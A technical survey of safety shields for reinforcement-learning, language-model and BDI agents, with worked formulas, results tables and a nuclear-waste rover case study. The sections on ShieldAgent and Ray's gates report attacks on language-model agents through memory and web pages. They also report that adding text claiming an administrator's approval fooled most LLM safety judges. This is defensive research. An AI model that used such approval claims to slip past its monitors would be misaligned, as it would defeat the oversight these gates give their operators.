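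The guarantee is then as strong as with full observation, but the shield is harder to compute. A model with $n$ states has up to $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets of possible states, and the problem is EXPTIME-complete. Carr and colleagues still computed each shield for the grid worlds they tested in only a few minutes. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu have since worked on compositional shields for the same setting.

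The table gives the average number of violations over six tasks for one learning algorithm. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, each with at most one violation.

| Training condition | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |

Giving an unshielded agent the set of possible states as an extra input did not make it safe. The set summarises what has happened, but the agent still has to try actions to learn which ones are dangerous.

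### Observations that arrive late

With a delay, the shield knows an earlier state exactly and also knows every action since then. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) assumes a worst-case delay of $\delta$ steps. If $s$ is the last known state and $a_1, \ldots, a_\delta$ are the actions since, the current state lies in the forward set

$$S_F = \{\,s_f : s \xrightarrow{i_1, a_1} \cdots \xrightarrow{i_\delta, a_\delta} s_f \text{ for some inputs } i_1, \ldots, i_\delta\,\}.$$

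For example, a car's sensors might report a pedestrian's position half a second late. A pedestrian who walks at up to 2 metres per second could now be anywhere within a metre of that position, so the car's action must be safe for all of these positions. When the shield has several safe corrections, it picks the one with the best average score over the forward set, where a state's score measures how much room it leaves for later corrections.

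The guarantee remains absolute as long as no delay exceeds $\delta$, but the right decision depends on the pending actions as well as the last known state. The number of possible sequences of pending actions grows exponentially with the delay. With five actions and a delay of four steps, each state has $5^4 = 625$ possible sequences.

The 2023 study tested the shields in the driving simulator CARLA, using a more reckless version of its standard driver. The shield's discrete model overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking so that it covered the car's continuous motion.

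### Continuous states and actions

The water tank's shield divides the level into whole litres. A similar grid for a robot's position, speed and steering can become very large, and it restricts corrections to a few fixed values. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead write the rules as a formula $\varphi(a, o, h)$ over real numbers, where $a$ is the action, $o$ the current observation and $h$ the shield's memory. Before deployment, a tool checks that the formula is realisable:

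$$\forall o\ \forall h\ \exists a:\ \varphi(a, o, h).$$

The shield has a permitted action whatever the robot observes and remembers. If the agent proposes a forbidden action during a run, an optimiser searches for the closest permitted one. If the optimiser runs out of time, a solver supplies any permitted action.

The main test was a wheeled robot that had to reach a target among unknown obstacles. It measured distances with laser beams. At each step it turned and then drove a distance $a_0$. Let $l$ be the distance measured by a forward beam and $\theta$ the beam's angle from the robot's left side after the turn. Let $W$ be the robot's width and $H$ the distance from the sensor to its front edge. The rule for driving forwards is

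$$l\,|\cos\theta| \le \tfrac{W}{2} \ \to\ a_0 + H < l\,|\sin\theta|.$$

If the beam hits something in the strip the robot is about to drive through, the robot has to stop short of it. The robot has no momentum in this model, so looking one step ahead is enough. The car approaching a cliff would need rules that also cover its braking distance.

With only the collision rules, some robots moved back and forth without getting anywhere, so Kim and colleagues added a rule against repeating a recent action in the same place. The two kinds of rule can conflict, because a robot close to an obstacle may have recently taken every action that avoids a collision. In one configuration, the robot ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. In another, it never ran out in 500 episodes, but the formal check proved that it could.

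The table shows results for a trained agent that Kim and colleagues made dangerous by withholding its distance readings, which the shield still received.

| Shield | Reached the target | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 78% |
| Collision rules | 40% | 0% |
| Collision and repetition rules | 47% | 1% |
| Both, with the closest permitted action | 69% | 1% |

The remaining collisions came from the limited sensors. Neighbouring beams were about 15 degrees apart, which leaves a gap of half a metre two metres away, wide enough for a post. The realisability proof still held, since the robot always had an action that satisfied the rules, but the rules prevent collisions only with obstacles that the beams detect. The method also assumes that the safety-relevant part of the robot's motion is known and deterministic. Otherwise, the realisability check might never finish.

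### Rules that change during the run

A robot that explores a building discovers new obstacles as it moves, so its safety specification keeps changing. Computing a new shield at every step is slow, and preparing one in advance for every arrangement of obstacles is impossible because an area of 400 cells has $2^{400}$ arrangements. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) prepare one basic shield for each cell and combine the relevant ones during the run.

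The combined shield first permits only the actions that all the relevant basic shields permit, which can leave the robot with no permitted action. For example, if a one-way corridor ends in a fork with an obstacle on each branch, the shield for the left obstacle permits only the right branch, and the shield for the right obstacle permits only the left. A second step removes such dead ends, then every action that could lead to one, and so on until every remaining state has a permitted action. This is the usual backward algorithm for safety games, but it runs faster because the basic shields have already excluded many transitions. The result permits exactly the same actions as a shield computed from scratch on the same grid.

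Preparation took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on the grid. In 70 test tasks per grid, combining shields was up to five times faster than recomputing them. But an update still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, while the robot in the model acts every 0.1 seconds, so a real robot would often have to wait for its shield.

The robot could also move into a position from which it cannot avoid an obstacle that has just come into view. To prevent this, the shield treats everything beyond the visible area as an obstacle, so the robot can always stay within the area it has already seen. If the next shield offers no safe action from the robot's current position, the robot keeps using the previous one. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot then stays safe and always has a permitted action, provided that no obstacle moves, so the proof doesn't cover a building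 with people in it. In the simulations, the robot sometimes got stuck, which a safety guarantee does not rule out.

### Several agents at once

Whether an action is safe can depend on what other agents do at the same moment. If two robots stand on opposite sides of a free cell, either can enter it, but not both. If each robot has its own shield that treats the other robot as an opponent, both shields have to block entry, and the cell stays empty. A central shield receives both proposed moves and can allow one of them.

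The number of joint actions a central shield has to check grows exponentially with the number of agents. Four robots with five actions each have $5^4 = 625$ joint actions. A factored design uses several smaller shields, each covering a group of agents or a part of the environment. With one shield for each pair, four robots need six shields, each checking 25 joint actions.

The overall guarantee then holds only if at least one shield covers each possible collision and the shields' corrections are compatible. For example, one shield might send a robot left to avoid its first neighbour, while another sends it right to avoid its second. Each correction is valid for its own pair of robots, but the robot can carry out only one.

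Kim and colleagues also tested their continuous shield on four agents that had to cross a shared area while keeping a minimum distance from one another. The agents had not learned to avoid collisions. Across four trained models, the shield reduced the collision rate from 35–49% to zero and raised the success rate from 53–66% to 93–97%. In this test the shield had full information about the agents' positions and knew how they moved, so the guarantee meant the same as it does for a single agent with a known model.

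### Unknown dynamics

If nobody knows how the environment responds, the designer has to learn it from data. But data can show only that a transition is possible, never that it is impossible. Suppose an event has not occurred in $n$ independent trials. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on its probability $p$ is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05,$$

which for $n = 1{,}000$ is about 0.003. An absolute shield has to know that $p$ is zero, and no number of trials can establish that.

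One response is to keep the known part of the model and estimate the rest. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets experts build shields whose safety proofs contain unknown parameters, which the shield estimates during the run. If the brakes of the car approaching a cliff at 20 metres per second are known only to slow it by between 2 and 5 metres per second squared, it has to start braking 100 metres from the edge. Once measurements show that the value is at least 4, 50 metres are enough. The guarantee is probabilistic because an estimate from noisy measurements can be wrong.

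Other methods, including *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learn the model. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds an approximate model while the agent trains. The similarly named dynamic shields of Corsi and colleagues adapt to new rules but keep the same model.

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, dispense with a model altogether. Their post-shield, called ADVICE, classifies actions by their similarity to earlier ones:

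1. The agent explores without a shield, typically for 500 to 1,000 episodes.
2. ADVICE labels each pair of a state and an action. A pair is unsafe if it led directly to a failure, and safe if it led directly to success or was the first step of an episode. It leaves out all other pairs as inconclusive.
3. A neural network learns to represent each pair as a point. If two points are a distance $d$ apart, the training loss is $d$ when their labels match and $\max(0, m-d)$ when they differ. This pulls similar pairs together and pushes different ones at least $m$ apart.
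4. When the agent proposes an action, ADVICE finds the nearest labelled points, for example the nearest ten. It permits the action if at least $K$ of them are safe.
5. Otherwise, it tests a range of alternatives and chooses the one with the highest estimated value among those that look safe.

ADVICE raises $K$ when violations become more frequent and lowers it when they become rarer. In tests, it had about half as many violations as other methods for safe exploration.

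ADVICE can reduce violations, but it gives no safety guarantee. It needs failures to learn from, and if no alternative looks safe, it allows the original action. Its labels also omit much of the information a winning region would contain. If a car goes over a cliff, only the last action is labelled unsafe. The earlier decision not to brake is labelled inconclusive, although the car could still have stopped then.

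### Language-model agents and written policies

An agent built on a language model acts by calling tools, for example to send an email, click a button or delete a file. It may work on websites that nobody has modelled, under rules written in ordinary prose. *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) presents a second language-model agent that translates such rules into logic and checks the first agent's actions against them.

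One of their examples comes from the handbook of the software company GitLab, which forbids users to access, change, delete or pass on confidential information without authorisation. For deletion, ShieldAgent turns this into

$$(\mathit{confidential} \land \neg\,\mathit{authorised}) \to \neg\,\mathit{delete}.$$

A language model first splits the document into separate policies, each with its definitions, scope and source. It then translates each policy into temporal logic for finite traces. Further passes replace vague conditions with ones that can be checked as true or false, and merge duplicates. Human experts can correct the result. Finally, ShieldAgent groups the rules by the actions they concern.

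When the agent tries to delete a file, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules about deletion. It searches the agent's history and uses other models to decide whether the file is confidential and whether the user has permission. Code then checks each rule exactly, but it relies on these earlier judgments, which may be wrong.

Because the extracted rules may also be wrong, each rule $r$ has a learned weight $\theta_r$. ShieldAgent compares two possible worlds, one in which the agent acts ($a=1$) and one in which it does not ($a=0$). The probability of each is

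$$P(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Bigl(\sum_{r \text{ satisfied}} \theta_r\Bigr),$$

where $Z$ makes the two probabilities add up to 1. ShieldAgent permits the action if $P(1) - P(0) \ge \epsilon$, where the user sets the threshold $\epsilon$.

Suppose the deletion rule is the only one, the file is confidential and the user has no authorisation. With a weight of 2, the probabilities are 0.12 for deleting and 0.88 for not deleting. The difference is −0.76, so a threshold of −0.1 blocks the deletion. With a weight of 0.1, the difference is −0.05 and the same threshold permits the deletion. The logic correctly detects a violation in both cases, but unlike a classical shield, the system may still allow the action.

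Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on recorded actions from six web environments, including actions by agents under attack. ShieldAgent found 90.1% of the violated rules, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. Its overall accuracy was 90.4% for attacks on the agent's memory and 91.7% for attacks through web pages, compared with 82.0% and 84.8% for the best alternatives.

In a live test, ShieldAgent checked each step and gave the agent feedback. Among successfully completed GitLab tasks, the share that complied with all policies rose from 22.8% to 50.7%. About half still broke a policy, even though ShieldAgent performed well on recordings. The best result was 80.5%, for tasks on a map website. Translating a policy into a formula makes a decision easier to explain and check, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will comply.

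### What a fallible judge can guarantee

Ray studies what a gate can enforce if it must allow or block each tool call before the call takes effect. The running example is an assistant that must not email personal information to unapproved recipients, transfer more than a fixed amount per day to any recipient, or send anything after the user withdraws permission.

A program can check the last two rules exactly, using a counter for each recipient and a record of the withdrawal. For rules of this kind, Ray proves that a gate can enforce a safety property if and only if it can recognise the property's good prefixes, meaning traces that are not yet bad prefixes. The guarantee is absolute and needs no environment model, because the rules concern only the assistant's own actions. The gate always has a safe option because blocking a call has no external effect, whereas a circuit that must produce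 an output at every step may not have one.

The first rule requires a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether a text contains personal information. The judge scores each call, and the gate blocks calls that score above a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless calls. For any given miss rate, statistical theory gives the lowest rate of false blocks that a gate using the same information can achieve.

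The designer can obtain a guarantee by using a sample of known violations to set the threshold, a method called conformal calibration. For an episode of $H$ steps, the designer limits the miss rate at each step to $\delta/H$. The probability of an unsafe episode is then at most $\delta$, because the risks of the $H$ steps sum to at most $\delta$. This bound requires future violations to resemble those in the sample. It is also an average over episodes and possible samples, so it does not guarantee that any particular episode will be safe.

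Blocking everything always satisfies the limit on missed violations, and sometimes it is the only option that does. Ray tested 23 judges on single decisions with a limit of 5%, and every calibrated threshold blocked everything. The sample size is enough to explain this. Each calibration used about half of the 35 violations, and with $n$ violations the method cannot certify a miss rate below $1/(n+1)$, even if the judge makes no mistakes. For $n = 18$ this is 5.3%, just above the limit. With a limit of 10%, one judge missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless items.

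Ray also ran an agent with and without two gates, for 949 episodes each:

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0% | 25.4% |
| Lighter | 3.2% | 12% | 24.3% |
| Stricter | 0.4% | 78% | 18.0% |

The lighter gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant. The stricter gate clearly reduced attacks, but it did so by blocking most calls.

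A gate can also change what the agent does next. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate, but five succeeded only with it. Ray shows that such effects cannot be predicted from records of an agent running without a gate, because two agents may behave identically until a gate blocks them, after which one stops and the other attempts a new violation. Calculating the best possible gate would require a model of how the agent reacts to being blocked.

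The calibrated guarantee fails if an attacker can influence what the judge reads. Ray added a short text claiming an administrator's approval to each item. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most $\eta$ at any threshold, the limit on unsafe episodes becomes

$$\min(1,\ \delta + H\eta).$$

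For $\delta = 0.05$, ten steps and $\eta = 0.2$, this is 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. A designer who knows $\eta$ can restore the original limit by calibrating for a miss rate of $\delta/H - \eta$ at each step, but only if $\eta$ is smaller than $\delta/H$, which is 0.005 in this example. Tests with particular attacks cannot establish that $\eta$ is this small, because a stronger attack may exist.

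## Shields for the plans of BDI agents

A BDI agent often has several plans for the same goal. A shield can therefore cover a single plan, and when it blocks a step, the agent can try another. In *Safety Shields, an Automated Failure Handling Mechanism for BDI Agents*, Ferrando and Cardoso (2022) described shields that detect and block violations. In 2023, they added automatic recovery, which undoes the effects of the failed plan and then looks for an alternative. Both versions modify the loop in which an agent selects plans and executes their steps.

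### The reasoning cycle

Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming*, define this loop for AgentSpeak(L). Jason, a widely used interpreter for the language, adds one step (step 9 below). A normal pass through the loop looks like this:

1. Process an incoming message.
2. Select an event, such as a new belief or a new goal.
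3. Find the relevant plans, whose triggers match the event.
4. Keep the applicable plans, whose contexts follow from the agent's beliefs.
5. Select one applicable plan, usually the first in the program.
6. Add this plan to the agent's intentions.
7. Select an intention.
8. Execute the next step of the plan on top of that intention.
9. Process the results of actions.
10. Remove finished plans.

An event is a pair $\langle te, i\rangle$ of a trigger $te$ and an intention $i$. For a subgoal, $i$ is the intention waiting for it. Events from perception have an empty intention, so a plan that responds to one starts a new intention stack.

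Changes to beliefs work differently from subgoals. When a plan adds a belief, the agent stores it immediately in step 8 and creates an event so that other plans can react to it. This event has an empty intention, even though a plan caused it.

In *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak*, Bordini and Hübner introduced step 9 because actions can fail, for example when something blocks a robot's path. The intention now waits for feedback from the environment on whether the action succeeded.

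### Failure plans in Jason

Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, list three reasons why a plan can fail: the agent has no relevant or applicable plan for a subgoal, a query to its beliefs has no answer, or an action fails. When a plan for goal `g` fails, Jason creates the event `-!g`, and the programmer can write a plan to handle it. This failure plan usually cleans up and may then try the goal again. For example, a robot that fails to deliver a parcel might return it to the depot before trying another route. Under Bordini and Hübner's rules, the agent drops the whole intention if it has no plan for `-!g`.

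The simplest way to try again is

`-!g : true <- !g`

When a plan for a goal `g` fails, the agent may select the same plan again, fail again and never stop. Hübner and colleagues solve this with a programming pattern. Each plan for `g` first adds a belief that the plan has been tried, and its context excludes the plan if the agent already holds that belief. The agent deletes these beliefs once it achieves `g`. The 2023 shields use a similar record.

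### Attaching and removing a shield

The programmer attaches a shield by writing an annotation such as `@shield1[φ]` above a plan, where $\varphi$ is the formula to enforce. Annotations normally have no effect on an AgentSpeak agent, so Ferrando and Cardoso extend the reasoning cycle to interpret them. In the 2023 version, a shield is a tuple

$$\langle \sigma, \varphi, i, \mathit{ids} \rangle.$$

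- $\sigma$ is the trace of events observed since the plan started.
- $\varphi$ is the formula. The theory allows any formalism, but the prototype uses LTL.
- $i$ is the intention as it was before the agent placed the shielded plan on top. It is empty if the plan started a new intention.
- $\mathit{ids}$ lists the plans that the agent has already tried.

The 2022 version has no list of tried plans.

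The agent creates the shield in step 6, with an empty trace and an empty list. Each intention now has a set of shields, and each shield observes only the events of its own intention. These include the steps of any subplans, because subplans are on the same stack. The trace excludes the actions of other intentions running at the same time.

In step 10, the agent uses $i$ to decide when to remove the shield. Suppose a delivery plan has reached the subgoal `!reach(address)` and the agent selects a shielded plan for it. The shield stores the waiting delivery plan as $i$. When the shielded plan ends, the delivery plan is back on top of the stack and the stack matches $i$, so the agent removes the shield. If $i$ is empty, the intention and its shields disappear together when the plan ends.

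### Checks before goals and actions

In step 3, the agent checks whether a new subgoal is compatible with its shields. For a trigger $te$ and a set of shields $S$, a plan is relevant only if its trigger matches and

$$\sigma_s \cdot te \models \varphi_s \quad \text{for every } s \in S,$$

where $\sigma_s \cdot te$ is the shield's trace with the new event at the end. If the event violates any of the formulas, the agent finds no relevant plan and the subgoal fails. The agent also excludes plans that it has already tried at the same depth of the stack. If it does find and select a plan, it adds the event to each trace and the plan's identifier to each list.

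The agent makes a second check in step 9. Before executing an action $a$, it tests whether $\sigma_s \cdot a \models \varphi_s$ for every shield. If so, it executes the action and extends the traces. Otherwise, it discards the action and creates a failure event for the goal of the current plan.

Because $\sigma_s$ is finite, the agent has to treat an inconclusive verdict as a pass. A step therefore fails the check only if it completes a bad prefix. The 2023 version accepts any LTL formula, but a shield for a liveness property would never block anything.

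### Restoring and retrying

When a shield blocks a step, the plan may already have changed the world. Recovery therefore starts by undoing the plan's earlier steps, beginning with the last. For a trace of $n$ events,

$$\mathit{restore}(\sigma) = [\,\mathit{opposite}(\sigma_n), \ldots, \mathit{opposite}(\sigma_1)\,].$$

For example, if a robot opened a door and then drove through it, the robot has to drive back before it closes the door.

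The agent can reverse changes to its beliefs automatically, by deleting what it added and restoring what it deleted. For actions, the programmer has to supply a list of opposites. Some actions take several others to undo, and some, such as sending a message, have no opposite. Ferrando and Cardoso argue that an irreversible action merely leaves the agent with fewer alternatives, or none. But the remaining alternatives may also start from a state their programmer didn't expect. If a robot has already handed over one parcel, a plan that begins by loading both parcels will not work. Ferrando and Cardoso later wrote in *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields* that actions often have irreversible and unpredictable effects. Their newer shields suspend a plan instead of undoing it.

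In the second part of recovery, the agent tries the same goal again. Restoring tends to recreate the conditions under which the agent chose the failed plan, so it would probably choose that plan again without the list of tried plans. If no untried plan is applicable, the goal fails and the agent runs whatever failure plan the programmer has written.

The record includes the depth because a plan may legitimately call itself. A plan that searches a building might inspect one room and then call the same goal for the remaining rooms. Each call is one level deeper in the stack, so it doesn't count as a repetition. A retry should have the same depth as the original attempt, so the agent's depth count must exclude the failed plan, which Jason leaves on the stack while the failure plan runs.

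### The inspection rover

Ferrando and Cardoso's case study is a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. It starts at waypoint `wp1` and has to inspect the barrels there and at `wp3`. A slightly shortened version of its program is:

```
fast.
position(wp1).

@shield1[G(+rad(low))]
+!inspect_plant : fast <-
    !inspect(wp1);
    move_to(wp2, R2);  +rad(R2);
    move_to(wp3, R3);  +rad(R3);
    !inspect(wp3).

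+!inspect_plant : true <-
    !inspect(wp1);
    move_to(wp4, R4);  +rad(R4);
    move_to(wp3, R3);  +rad(R3);
    !inspect(wp3).

+!inspect(W) : true <- inspect_barrel(W, Result).
```

The belief `fast` means the inspection should be quick. The first plan takes the short route through `wp2`, and the second goes through `wp4`. The action `move_to` takes the rover to a waypoint and returns the radiation level there as its second argument. The agent then stores this level as a belief.

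Suppose the radiation is high at `wp2` and low everywhere else. The intended run is as follows:

| Command | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `!inspect(wp1)` | Passes | The rover inspects the first barrel |
| `move_to(wp2, R2)` | Passes, because `R2` has no value yet | The rover reaches `wp2`, and `R2` becomes `high` |
| `+rad(high)` | Fails | The agent doesn't store the belief, and the plan fails |
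| Restore | | The rover drives back to `wp1` |
| Retry `!inspect_plant` | Excludes the first plan | The agent selects the second plan |
| `!inspect(wp1)` | Passes | The rover inspects the first barrel again |
| `move_to(wp4, R4)`, `+rad(low)` | Pass | The rover reaches `wp4` |
| `move_to(wp3, R3)`, `+rad(low)` | Pass | The rover reaches `wp3` |
| `!inspect(wp3)` | Passes | The rover inspects the second barrel |

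The belief `fast` still holds after the rover returns to `wp1`, so the first plan in the program is still applicable. Without the record of tried plans, the rover would drive back and forth between `wp1` and `wp2` forever, exposing itself to the radiation each time.

The opposite of `move_to(wp2, R2)` depends on where the rover was before, so the programmer's list can't contain a fixed command for it. The agent needs a way to look up the previous waypoint.

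The recovery can also fail if something blocks the way back to `wp1`. Under Bordini and Hübner's rules, the agent then drops the whole mission and leaves the rover at `wp2`, unless the programmer has written a failure plan for this case.

Only the first plan has an annotation, so an agent that did not believe `fast` would start with the second plan and have no shield. The first plan's shield apparently stays active during a retry, because after a failure the prototype removes it only if the retry also fails.

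### Interpreting the rover's formula

Under the usual semantics of LTL, `G(+rad(low))` requires every event in the trace to be the addition of `rad(low)`. The shield would then block the rover's first command, because inspecting a barrel is a different event.

Ferrando and Cardoso paraphrase the formula as the requirement that the perceived radiation level is always low, so it might describe the agent's beliefs instead of its events. Under that reading, the requirement fails before the rover has moved, because the agent initially believes only `fast` and `position(wp1)`, neither of which is about radiation.

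The example works if the formula restricts only the addition of radiation readings, and each new reading has to be low. With two possible levels, this is

$$G\,\neg(+\mathit{rad}(\mathit{high})).$$

The shield then always allows inspecting and driving, and blocks only the addition of `rad(high)`. The programmer could write the formula in this form, or the monitor could ignore all events except new radiation readings.

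### Detection after arrival

The rover learns the radiation level at `wp2` by moving there. The shield allows the move because `R2` has no value yet. The first step the shield can block is the belief update after the rover arrives, so it prevents the rover from continuing along this route but not from entering the contaminated area. The trace satisfies the formula only because the agent never records the high reading.

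The blocked update also means that the agent has no belief that `wp2` is dangerous, so its beliefs would not prevent a later mission from sending the rover there again. The problem is worse if the contaminated waypoint is `wp3`. The rover would reach it through `wp2`, detect high radiation and return to `wp1`. It would then select the second plan and drive to `wp3` again through `wp4`, because the shield records only which plans the agent has tried.

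To keep the rover out of a dangerous waypoint, the agent would need information about the waypoint before the rover moves there. If the agent had a radiation map showing that `wp2` was dangerous, the programmer could use a formula that forbids `move_to(wp2, _)`. The check in step 9 would then block the move itself. The car approaching the cliff poses the same problem.

If a sensor reported radiation as a perception instead of as the result of an action, the event would have an empty intention and wouldn't enter the shield's trace.

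### A nested shield

Ferrando and Cardoso also attach a second shield to the plan for `!inspect`, with a formula that combines two conditions:

$$(+\mathit{rad}(\mathit{low})\;U\;\mathit{inspect}(\mathit{ok})) \lor (+\mathit{rad}(\mathit{high})\;U\;\mathit{inspect}(\mathit{leakage})).$$

Here $\mathit{inspect}(\mathit{ok})$ means an inspection that finds no problem, and $\mathit{inspect}(\mathit{leakage})$ means one that finds a leak. The aim is for the two sensors to agree, so that the rover finds a leak exactly when the radiation is high. Both shields check every command while the agent executes `!inspect`.

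However, this formula would not detect a disagreement in the program above. The new shield starts with an empty trace, and the first action in `!inspect` is the inspection. An "until" formula is true if its second condition holds at the first step, so either inspection result satisfies the formula, whatever the radiation level. For the formula to detect a disagreement, the plan would have to take the radiation reading after `!inspect` begins. Even then, the first shield would block a high reading before the second could compare it with the inspection result.

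The result of an inspection also isn't available until the action has finished, so a check before the action can't reject it. The agent would need another check afterwards.

### Whether the recovery rule can fire

The formal rules don't quite produce the rover's recovery. The agent blocks an action $a$ if

$$\sigma \cdot a \not\models \varphi,$$

but the rule that starts the recovery applies only if

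$$\sigma \not\models \varphi.$$

The rule for a blocked action $a$ doesn't add $a$ to the trace $\sigma$. Every earlier event passed its check, so $\sigma$ still satisfies the formula and the recovery rule can't fire. A blocked subgoal can't trigger the recovery rule either, because the agent adds a subgoal to the trace only after selecting a plan for it.

The shield still blocks the action, but nothing is restored or retried. Instead, the agent uses the programmer's failure plan, or drops the intention if there is none.

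Adding $a$ to the trace would make the rule fire but cause two other problems. First, a bad prefix stays bad whatever follows, so the shield would block every later step, including those of the alternative plan. Second, the agent would try to undo an action it never carried out. A better repair is to leave the trace unchanged and record the violation separately. The prototype does this with a belief called `violated`, which identifies the intention and contains the commands that restore the earlier state. Its failure plan has the form

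`-!plan : violated(I, Cmds) <- !restore(Cmds); !plan`

with an additional condition that `I` is the current intention.

The prototype also checks every belief update before carrying it out, although Ferrando and Cardoso don't give a new rule for this. Without this check, under the rules of Vieira and colleagues, the agent stores `rad(high)` in step 8, before it selects the resulting event. The rover's shield doesn't check this event later, because the event has an empty intention.

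Another gap is that a retry could select the same plan again, because the plan is missing from its own shield's list of tried plans. The agent adds a plan to the lists of existing shields in step 5, but creates the plan's own shield only in step 6. The prototype avoids this problem because each plan adds itself to a list in the agent's beliefs as soon as it starts.

The record of tried plans can also exclude a plan that has worked. Each of the rover's routes calls `!inspect` twice at the same depth, once for each barrel. After the first call, the plan for `!inspect` is on the list, so the formal rules exclude it from the second call. Hübner and colleagues' pattern avoids this by including the goal in each mark, so `inspect(wp1)` and `inspect(wp3)` have different marks. Ferrando and Cardoso's agent would need to make a similar distinction or delete a plan from the list when it succeeds.

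Restoring also needs an exception for commands that had no effect. The full rover program deletes `rad(R2)` just before adding it. If the reading is high, the trace ends with the deletion of `rad(high)`, so the reversed list would start by adding `rad(high)`, which the shield has just blocked. Ferrando and Cardoso list only the return to `wp1` as a command to restore. This is sensible, since the deletion changed nothing if the belief wasn't there. An implementation therefore has to record which commands changed something.

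### The prototype

Ferrando and Cardoso built their prototype in JaCaMo, a platform that combines Jason with software objects called artefacts, which agents can observe and use. They wanted to avoid changing Jason's source code, so a program inserts the checks into the agent's plans before the agent runs. The first part of the rover's plan becomes:

```
+!inspect_plant : fast <-
    add_shield("...");
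    update_shields(inspect(wp1));     !inspect(wp1);
    update_shields(move_to(wp2, R2)); move_to(wp2, R2);
    update_shields(+rad(R2));         +rad(R2);
    ...
    remove_shield("...").
```

Each agent has one artefact that stores all its shields and passes events to monitors generated from the LTL formulas. If the next command would violate a formula, `update_shields` fails. Jason treats this like any other failed action, so the command doesn't run and the plan fails.

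Ferrando and Cardoso argue that a programmer could write the same checks by hand, but would have to repeat them before every command and rewrite them whenever the requirement changed. With a shield, the programmer only has to change the formula. However, they consider modifying the reasoning cycle a more suitable long-term solution than inserting code.

### Measurements

Inserting the checks took time proportional to the number of plans, and less than half a second for about 1,000 plans. This happens only once, before the agent starts. Three further tests measured the cost while the agent runs:

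| Test | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single plan | Number of commands, with none, half or all of them shielded | Noticeable overhead that grows linearly with the number of commands |
| Parallel plans | Number of plans, each with 50 commands and a shield | Noticeable overhead, but the same type of growth as without shields |
| Nested plans | Number of plans, each calling the next and each with a shield | Highest overhead |

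The linear growth is what one would expect, since a monitor takes constant time for each command. With nested shields, a command at depth $k$ has to pass $k$ checks. If there are $n$ nested plans with $m$ commands each, the total number of checks is

$$m\,(1 + 2 + \cdots + n) = \frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}.$$

Ten nested plans with 50 commands each require 2,750 checks if every plan has a shield, compared with 500 if only the outermost plan has one. Ferrando and Cardoso consider such deep nesting unlikely in practice. They suggest that giving each shield its own artefact could improve performance.

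These tests used stub actions, which stand in for real actions without doing their work. The relative overhead would probably be much smaller for a physical rover, which might need several seconds to reach a waypoint. The measurements covered detecting violations, but not how long recovery takes or how often it succeeds. The only case study, the rover, illustrates the method but does not measure how much safer the shield makes the agent.

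### Other ways to constrain a BDI agent

BDI programmers already have several ways to prevent or handle unwanted behaviour, and each requires different information from them:

| Mechanism | When it acts | What the programmer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Context condition | Before a plan starts | A condition on the agent's beliefs |
| Jason failure plan | After a plan fails | Clean-up steps and a decision whether to try again |
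| Reactive maintenance goal | After a condition becomes false | The condition and a goal that restores it |
| Proactive maintenance goal | When the agent predicts that a condition will become false | The condition, a prediction method and a preventive goal |
| Safety shield | Before each step of a plan | A formula, opposite actions and alternative plans |
| Norm enforcement | Before or after a violation, depending on the method | A norm and a way to block or punish violations |

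A context condition is enough if the agent has the relevant information when it chooses a plan. For example, if the rover already knew that `wp2` was contaminated, a context condition could exclude the first route without a shield.

Failure plans are more flexible than automatic recovery because the programmer can adapt the response to the situation. After the rover detects high radiation, a failure plan could send it to a decontamination station instead of back to `wp1`. However, a failure plan doesn't detect unsafe behaviour. If the rover reaches `wp2` and stores `rad(high)` without an error, Jason doesn't start the failure plan. A shield turns the violation into a failure, which a hand-written failure plan can handle. The 2022 version relies entirely on this combination.

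Maintenance goals differ more from shields, because they can start new activities. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, describe them as tuples

$$\mathit{maintain}(C, \pi, R, P, S, F).$$

$C$ is the condition to maintain, and $\pi$ is the method for predicting when $C$ will fail. $R$ is the goal of restoring $C$, and $P$ is the goal of preventing it from failing. The maintenance goal ends when the success condition $S$ or the failure condition $F$ becomes true.

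In Ferrando and Cardoso's example, a robot searches for survivors of an air crash and must keep its battery charged. At one point it has 30 minutes of charge left and expects to need at least 15 to return to its search area, so it recharges first. A shield could enforce a minimum battery level by blocking the journey, but it wouldn't send the robot to the charger unless one of the alternative plans already included charging. They acknowledge that their shields only exclude options and add no new knowledge of what to do.

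A proactive maintenance goal can also act earlier than the rover's shield, but it relies on a prediction. If the robot in the example underestimates the charge needed for the journey, it may not recharge in time. Reactive maintenance goals need no prediction, but they act only after the condition has failed. Hübner and colleagues show how to program a reactive goal in Jason with a short plan that responds to the deletion of a belief. Their cleaning robot deletes the belief that its battery is charged when the level falls below 20%, and this deletion triggers a plan to look for a power supply.

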